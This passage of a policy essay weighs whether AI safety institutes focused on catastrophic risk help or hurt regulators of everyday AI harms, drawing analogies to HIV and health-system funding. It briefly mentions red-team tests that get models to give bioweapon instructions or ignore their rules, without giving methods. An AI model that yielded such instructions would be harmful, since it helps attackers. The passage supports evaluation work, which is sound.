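In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Budd praised its research on these models for exposing serious security weaknesses, so that businesses could avoid unsafe products. A small firm could read the results for free before choosing a customer service chatbot.

If the center carries out the next evaluation in secret, the government still pays for the testers and the computing power. The NSA may learn as much as before, but the small firm learns nothing. In the formula for net effects, spending on the targeted program (T) stays the same, while the general capacity gained per dollar (s) falls. The losses (d) don't fall, because a consumer agency that lost a tester to the center still lacks her when her work is classified.

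Other government agencies may also lose access to the center's findings. Even before the reported order, the center shared its national security findings mainly through a task force whose members came from defense, homeland security, energy, health research and the NSA. Neither the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission nor the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer fraud, was listed as a member in March 2026. Their staff could read whatever the center published. Once results are classified, staff need a security clearance and a reason to see them, and someone investigating AI-written scam e-mails may have neither.

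Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. When the center published its methods, a university researcher could repeat a test and show that the scoring was wrong. The center's staff are less likely to get that kind of help with a classified test, and they can't teach the method to outsiders.

Institutes have good reason to withhold their test questions and the most dangerous answers. A list of the exact questions that got a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus would help a terrorist. Publishing questions can also spoil the test, because developers may train the next model on them, deliberately or not. But an institute can usually still release its software, describe its methods and say whether a model did better or worse than the last one.

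UK AISI has kept much more of its work open than the American center has, although it also depends on confidential access to companies' models. Anyone can download Inspect, and the survey on emotional support is public. If a future British government made the institute equally secretive, people could keep using their copies of Inspect, but they would have to fix bugs themselves and wouldn't see future surveys.

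### Did work on catastrophe cause the narrower remits?

The history of British AI policy makes it hard to blame catastrophic-risk work for the regulators' weakness. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces that policy back to 2016. For the next six years or so, Parliament and the government focused more on bias, privacy and transparency than on catastrophe, and they decided to leave AI mostly to existing regulators, with a light touch. The patchwork of regulators was therefore in place before ChatGPT made ministers worry about extreme risks. Ritchie and colleagues wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which concentrates on advanced AI, but the reports and strategies they cite are public.

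The timing of the renaming also suggests a political cause. Bias stayed in the remit until February 2025, a few weeks after Trump returned to office. If work on catastrophe had been squeezing out work on bias, bias might have lost its place in 2023, when the institute was new and short of staff. Trump had quickly revoked Biden's executive order on AI, parts of which dealt with civil liberties. The same week as the renaming, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which called for inclusive AI. Meyer saw the new remit as part of a British strategy of following Trump. Kyle said the remit would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy".

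The American case supports the same explanation. In July 2025 the administration's AI plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk management framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that use AI. The word "safety" had just been removed from the testing center's name, and within a year or so the center had also lost two directors and its public reports. If concern about catastrophe had pushed everyday harms aside, the center should have flourished. However, some of its work may have moved to the NSA, where outsiders can't see how much is done.

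In Britain, work on catastrophic risk did better because ministers could describe it as national security, and they could describe some everyday harms the same way. ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’ over safety* reports that the House of Lords committee that called fears of human extinction exaggerated wanted more attention to near-term security risks such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation. A year later, the renamed institute covered both. It mostly kept the harms that police and spies already cared about and dropped those that involved unfairness.

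The catastrophic-risk side still bears some responsibility. Work on bias is easy to drop from an institute founded to deal with extreme dangers, because a minister can claim, as Kyle did, that security was always the purpose. Kyle would have had more trouble claiming this if Sunak had founded a general institute for AI and the public.

But Sunak probably wouldn't have founded a general institute. British governments had worried about bias for years without creating anything on that scale, then created the institute within months of becoming worried about catastrophe. Without that worry, there would probably be no criminal misuse team, no survey of emotional support and no Inspect. Fraud investigators and people who study chatbots have probably gained from the institute, while victims of discrimination have gained little but may not have lost much. Similarly, bioterrorism grants paid for laboratories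 that were useful in other outbreaks but did nothing for people with addictions.

Parliament's time may be a bigger problem than the institute's remit. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI law that protects people from discrimination and invasions of privacy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants laws too, but most of the ten gaps it identifies concern the developers of frontier models, such as the lack of any power to stop a dangerous release. (It also calls for better ways to get redress and for a framework of digital rights.)

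On November 30, 2026, Burnham read MPs part of a letter in which UK AISI warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He proposed four principles for international talks: human control, transparency about risks, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. He didn't mention discrimination or privacy when he explained them. If the government bases its AI bill on those principles and leaves people's rights for a later year, critics will have a much better example of crowding out than the renaming of an institute.

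## When does a targeted program build general capacity, and does AI meet those conditions?

UK AISI has helped fraud investigators mostly as a by-product of its security work. Health donors have tried for about twenty years to produce such benefits deliberately through diagonal programs, with weaker results than supporters hoped.

### How a diagonal program works

Suppose a donor wants 50,000 more people on HIV treatment. It could open its own AIDS clinics, hire nurses for them and import the drugs. Or it could find out why ordinary clinics can't treat those patients. If drugs arrive late and the clinics have too few nurses, it could pay to fix the national drug supply and train more nurses, who would also treat children with pneumonia.

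Ooms and colleagues thought AIDS programs would eventually have to build general health capacity. Getting AIDS drugs to everyone in Africa who needed them would take the equivalent of 427,500 full-time health workers, and programs couldn't keep hiring them away from existing clinics. They compared AIDS services to islands in a swamp, which crumble unless programs widen their bases, and they expected the bases of neighboring islands to meet in time.

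Starting from one disease also made it easier to spend the money. Between 1999 and 2005, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) allowed governments in 29 African countries to spend an average of 27 cents of each additional dollar of aid on programs. Most of the rest went to paying down debt or building up reserves. In Mozambique, the IMF's spending limit covered general aid but not projects that donors financed directly. Money given for AIDS drugs was therefore spent on them, while most of a donation for clinics in general might be saved.

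The Center for Global Development replied in 2008 that the island picture obscured the cost, because a pile of sand with gentler slopes needs more sand to reach the same height. It challenged supporters to say which parts of the health system a disease program needs and which it can leave out, since a program that strengthens everything is just an expensive general program. Ooms and colleagues had estimated that a fund for general health care would cost about $28 billion a year, while donors had recently pledged the Global Fund a little over $3 billion a year.

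### What the health-system grants achieved

The Global Fund, Gavi and PEPFAR all put money into health systems while keeping their original targets. Gavi began offering health-system grants in 2005, after finding that weak health systems were undermining its vaccination work. By 2015 these made up $170 million of its $1.6 billion in grants.

Much of the money labeled "health systems" was tied to the disease the donor was targeting. In a random sample of 52 grants from one of the Global Fund's earlier rounds, 37% of the money went to health systems, but only 38% of that, or about 14% of the total, paid for things the whole system could use. *Ambitions and realities* (Salisbury, Nawaz and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between strengthening a health system and filling a gap in it. Paying a nurse's salary for three years fills a gap, while expanding a nursing school strengthens the system,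 because the school may still be training nurses in twenty years.

The Global Fund's *Strategic Review 2023* (2024) found that its health-system grants from 2017 to 2022 had a limited impact on building lasting systems. Most of the grants were short-term and tied to particular diseases. Countries had no set amount to spend on health systems, so that work competed for funding with treatment for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Disease departments often ran the health-system grants too, but they lacked the capacity to coordinate with the rest of the ministry. Outside consultants wrote the review after visiting 12 countries and interviewing about 100 people elsewhere.

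The best results were in health information systems, which received about 40% of the health-system money. Countries moved records from paper to computers and merged disease reports with national ones, and the data became more complete. But reports were still often late, and officials didn't use them enough.

The Global Fund has since put more money into this work. *CHEAT SHEET Global Fund Results Report 2025 on 2024 results* (2025), by the advocacy group Women4GlobalFund, gives a figure of $6.1 billion for the funding cycle then under way. But money may no longer have been the main obstacle. Aidspan, a watchdog that follows the Fund, thought the key constraint was countries' capacity to carry out the projects. This is a problem for a diagonal program because the countries that most need stronger systems have the most trouble using money to build them.

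The Global Fund's *Chief Evaluation and Learning Officer (CELO) Learning and Synthesis Report* (2026) found the same pattern in community health work, such as patient groups that monitor local clinics. Grants achieved more where local systems were already mature. Separate disease programs had worked against the Fund's own investments in shared systems.

There is much less evidence on whether any of this helped patients with other illnesses. Itad's *HSS Evaluation Collaborative* (2022) reports that Gavi and the Global Fund had mostly evaluated the delivery of vaccines and disease services, with little attention to wider benefits. The review of 50 studies of vertical programs found a similar gap.

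PEPFAR's record shows that spending on general support can be a misleading sign of progress. KFF's *Which PEPFAR Investments Drive HIV Outcomes?* examined the program's spending in 22 countries from 2018 to 2023. About 47% of the spending, or $1.76 billion a year, went to "non-service delivery", such as training, technical advice and data collection. Each additional $1 million of non-service spending in a country was associated with a drop of 0.06 percentage points in the share of HIV patients on treatment whose virus was under control. The same amount spent on programs for particular groups, such as orphans or young women, was associated with a rise of 0.11 points.

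KFF concludes that PEPFAR could cut some non-service spending without harming its HIV results. That may be right, but the negative association between non-service spending and control of the virus is weak evidence for it. Control of the virus improved in 20 of the 22 countries, while non-service spending fell in 19. KFF lists adjustments for income and health coverage but none for the passage of time, so a general improvement in treatment could have produced the association by itself. The analysis also measured only HIV results, so it would have missed other benefits of the spending, such as training that helped nurses treat pneumonia.

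### The Lusaka Agenda and the final grants

In December 2023, governments, donors and the big health initiatives produced the Lusaka Agenda, which calls on the initiatives to strengthen primary care, follow each country's own priorities and help governments take over the cost. One aim is to reduce the burden on governments of dealing with many donors at once. According to Balabanova and colleagues, Tanzania's government in the late 1990s had to prepare 2,400 reports every quarter, and senior officials hosted 1,000 meetings a year. The government eventually declared a four-month annual holiday from donor visits.

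Progress on the Lusaka Agenda has mostly been in written plans. African health ministers endorsed a roadmap in August 2024, according to the African Constituency Bureau's *The Lusaka Agenda Transforming Health Investments for Africa's Future*. The Center for Global Development noted that year that there were still no agreed measures of progress, and Africa's public health agency finished a monitoring framework only around the end of 2025. Think Global Health's *The Lusaka Agenda Shows the Power of Community Voices* reports that Malawi has put "one plan, one budget, one report" into its national health strategy, but that the wider commitments have not yet been acted on.

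Meanwhile, the Global Fund has raised only $12.68 billion for its next cycle, against an estimated need of $18 billion, according to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026). During that cycle, 61 disease programs in 35 countries will get their last grants. The Fund wants the remaining programs to work through primary care, but several board members warned against spending more time on system-wide reform while the Fund's own future was uncertain. Gavi has also reported "significantly reduced funding" for health systems.

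The Global Fund buys medicines in bulk for many countries, which lowers prices. Its board approved a reform that will let governments use the same purchasing platform with their own money, even after their grants end. A country that loses its malaria grant could then still get the Fund's price on malaria drugs.

Some African leaders think certain international health bodies should merge or close. A panel that Ghana's president, John Mahama, helped set up proposes that each closure have clear dates, a wind-down of five to ten years and an agreement at the start on who will take over each of the institution's functions (Cullinan 2026, *Accra Reset's Plan For Health Sovereignty Includes Closing Some Global Health Bodies*). By contrast, a task force that the World Health Assembly set up in May 2026 has a cautious mandate that largely avoids mergers (Sassmannshausen 2026, *Global Health Architecture*).

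### Do people neglect what nobody rewards?

A diagonal program can pay for a whole clinic and still distort what its staff do. The Center for Global Development warned of "unbalanced provider incentives" in the title of its 2008 reply. One form of this worry is that people neglect work that isn't rewarded. If a nurse earns a bonus for each HIV test and nothing for weighing babies, she may weigh fewer babies, even if the donor has given the clinic a new roof and a better scale.

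The Global Fund judges countries partly on whether they spend their grants on schedule. The *Strategic Review 2023* found that this can discourage countries from choosing health-system projects, which often take longer than handing out drugs.

Donors can pay for the whole job, as Malawi's donors did when they used HIV money to top up health workers' salaries, so that a nurse earns no more for HIV testing than for weighing babies. But donors then have less control over what their money buys, and someone still has to check that the babies get weighed. An AI institute that promotes researchers for finding ways to extract bioweapon instructions, but not for answering a regulator's questions about its software, will have the same problem as a clinic that pays nurses more for testing than for weighing.

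### Do general programs only look worse?

Gold's *Vertical dominance* (2025) argues that the usual methods of comparing health programs are biased against general ones. Funders rely on cost-effectiveness estimates, which often come from randomized trials. Researchers can give mosquito nets to 50 randomly chosen villages and compare them with 50 others, but they can't randomly give half of a country a better health ministry. The evidence for nets is therefore stronger, and funders keep choosing them even if a better ministry would save more lives per dollar.

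This is a good reason not to treat missing evidence as evidence of failure, but it can't explain all of the disappointing results. The evaluations of the Global Fund's health-system grants used interviews, documents and country visits, not randomized trials, and they still found that most of the grants were too short and too narrow to build much capacity.

Cost-effectiveness estimates can also favor general care. The Center for Global Development's *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions* estimates that a hypothetical clinic offering the four best treatments across all diseases would save 117 years of healthy life per $1,000, compared with 52 for one offering the four best HIV treatments. The first clinic was certain to do at least as well because it could also choose HIV treatments, so only the size of the gap is informative. The gap shows how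 much health is lost by restricting money to one disease, but not how well a grant to a health ministry works.

In AI, Gold's argument partly supports the opposite conclusion. A consumer agency could randomly give a scam warning to half of a bank's customers and count the losses in each group. Nobody can run a trial on whether an institute prevented a catastrophe, so funders who insisted on trials would favor some work on everyday harms. They might still neglect general capacity, because the value of a regulator with ten good engineers is much harder to measure than the effect of a scam warning.

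### Which conditions does AI meet?

Diagonal programs help most when they have to work through a service that other people already use, as HIV programs for mothers work through maternity clinics. The closest equivalent in AI is the model itself. Millions of people may use the same model for homework, medical questions and sorting job applications. Making that model harder to trick into ignoring its rules hinders both scammers and would-be terrorists. But this doesn't help with harms from simpler software, such as a prison's statistical risk scores.

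A targeted program also needs a supply of staff that can grow. AI has plenty of beginners but few people who can lead a testing team, so a new institute will harm other programs most in its first years. Even if the supply grows, regulators may not benefit if government pay scales keep them from hiring, much as IMF limits once kept health ministries from hiring nurses.

Making assets open is the condition that AI programs can meet at the lowest cost, since copying software costs almost nothing. But governments can withdraw access quickly, as happened when the American center stopped publishing. The Global Fund's purchasing platform suggests a safer arrangement, in which outsiders have a formal right to use the asset.

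Work on catastrophic AI risk has done less for the functions every regulator needs, such as reporting systems and legal powers to inspect software. California's channel for critical safety incidents doesn't help someone with a complaint about a hiring tool, and the AI Incident Database can't require companies to submit reports. Disease reports have been merged with national health records, and a government could similarly build one AI reporting system with a short common form and separate questions for cyberattacks, discrimination and chatbots that encourage self-harm.

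AI programs seem furthest from meeting the condition that the funder have an exit plan. Even the Inspect Evals library has had trouble paying for maintenance. Test software also becomes obsolete sooner than a laboratory refrigerator, because each new model may need new connections and harder questions. If donors' AI shares crashed, some grantees would have to close before anyone could take over their work. Following the African panel's approach to closures, a funder could decide now which agency will maintain its tests in ten years and start moving the salaries onto that agency's budget.

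### Where the health analogy fails

People harmed by AI have no single place to go, as patients do in a village with one clinic. A man who loses his savings to a cloned voice goes to his bank or the police, a woman rejected by a hiring tool may go to an employment tribunal, and the parents of a girl in a sexual deepfake may start with her school. Better equipment in a clinic can help every patient, but these institutions work under different laws and have separate staff and computer systems, so better test software at the police station doesn't help the tribunal. Spillovers in AI therefore tend to be narrower, unless they come through the model that all these cases have in common.

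AI safety programs also differ from malaria programs because the companies under oversight hold much of the expertise. These companies know their models better than anyone else, own the computers that run them and can usually offer higher salaries than a government. An engineer trained at a public institute may leave for a company, where her work could make a model safer for everyone or could become unavailable to regulators. Pharmaceutical companies raise some of the same problems, but a doctor can treat a patient without a drug company's permission, while UK AISI needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

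Nobody can count averted catastrophes the way PEPFAR counts patients on treatment. If ten years pass without an AI-assisted biological attack, the testing institutes may have prevented one, or nobody may have tried. This makes it hard for funders to decide whether a program deserves its budget and to plan an exit, since no event would mark the end of the work as the last case did for the smallpox campaign.

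These differences don't all make spillovers less likely. Health programs could damage existing clinics, but most regulators had little capacity to test AI when governments set up their AI institutes in 2023, so the institutes had less to damage. Nobody can measure the institutes' main results, so practical benefits for other agencies are among the few things an outsider can check.

### Two testing programs with the same budget

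Two hypothetical institutes test whether AI models help people make biological weapons. Each has $20 million a year and 40 testers, 15 of them from agencies that deal with everyday harms. One institute is closed and sends its results only to security officials. The other is open and publishes its software, but keeps dangerous questions and answers secret. It also lends regulators eight testers at a time and keeps paying the testers' salaries. All the figures are invented.

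| Effect on the other agencies, per year | Closed institute | Open institute |
|---|---|---|
| Grants they would otherwise have received | −$4 million | −$4 million |
| Work lost because 15 testers left | −$1.5 million | −$1.5 million |
| Work by the eight borrowed testers | $0 | +$2 million |
| Training that the borrowed testers give | $0 | +$1 million |
| Savings from using the software | $0 | +$3 million |
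| Fixes that developers make to their models | +$0.5 million | +$0.5 million |
| Net effect | −$5 million | +$1 million |

Each institute costs the other agencies $5.5 million, so d in the formula for net effects is 0.275. The closed institute gives back $0.5 million, so its s is 0.025 and its net effect is (0.025 − 0.275) × $20 million, or −$5 million. The open institute's s is 0.325, so its net effect is +$1 million.

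The two institutes do equal harm through funding, because openness doesn't restore a grant that went elsewhere. Their effects on staffing differ because of the staff loans, which let a regulator find out what it needs before it hires anyone. For example, a tester on loan might spend six months helping a consumer agency compare how readily chatbots write scam messages, and teach two officials to repeat the test.

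The software is worth $3 million only if it saves each of six agencies $500,000 a year. If four of them have no one who can install it, the savings fall to $1 million and the open institute's net effect becomes a loss of $1 million. Free tools and staff loans therefore depend on each other, and a government that offers only the tools may gain very little.

The table leaves out attention. The closed institute could do less harm there because its reports never reach the newspapers. When the open institute publishes an alarming result, a parliamentary committee might cancel its only hearing on welfare software to discuss bioweapons. Or the committee might become interested in AI testing for the first time and ask about welfare software too. The institute could make the second outcome more likely by inviting the regulators it works with to its briefing for the committee.

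### The case against broadening

When the open institute lends eight of its 40 testers to other agencies, it has a fifth less time for work on biological weapons. Suppose the full program reduces the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people by one in 1,000, which prevents 1,000 deaths a year on average. If its benefits shrink in proportion to its staff, lending out the testers leads to 200 more deaths a year, and six million dollars' worth of help for other agencies is far too little to justify that. If the program instead reduces the chance by one in ten million, lending out the testers leads to one more death every 50 years, and the help looks well worth providing.

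Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and near will therefore see spillovers as a poor measure of the program's value. If the greatest danger comes in the next three years, training that takes ten years to supply regulators with good engineers will be too late to reduce it, though it would still help with everyday harms.

Experience with health programs offers some support for keeping programs narrow. *An Opportunity for Diagonal Development in Global Surgery* argues for a diagonal approach to treating cleft lips, but says vertical programs are easier to scale up and well suited to emergencies. Ooms and colleagues cite an account in which Zambia's tuberculosis program suffered badly when the government merged it too quickly into general services. They also quote Halfdan Mahler, later a champion of primary health care, who warned in 1966 that integration requires "maximum involvement of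 all specialized personnel". The Global Fund now ranks fighting its three diseases above strengthening health systems.

But broadening a program can also help it reach its own target. Balabanova and colleagues report that in an African program against river blindness, more people took the drug in places that had added other health services. A lack of general capacity can also limit a narrow AI program, as a shortage of nurses limited AIDS treatment. If an institute discovers that a model gives usable instructions for making a virus, the finding may achieve little unless an official has the legal power to stop the release and the staff to check the developer's fix.

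This suggests that a program against catastrophic AI risk needs inspection powers, incident reports and officials who understand test results. Paying for these wouldn't dilute its work, and other regulators could use them if the law is broad enough. The program doesn't need lawyers who can prove discrimination or counselors for teenagers who have become dependent on a chatbot. Those would be an added expense, and a funder who believes catastrophe is close has little reason to pay for them.
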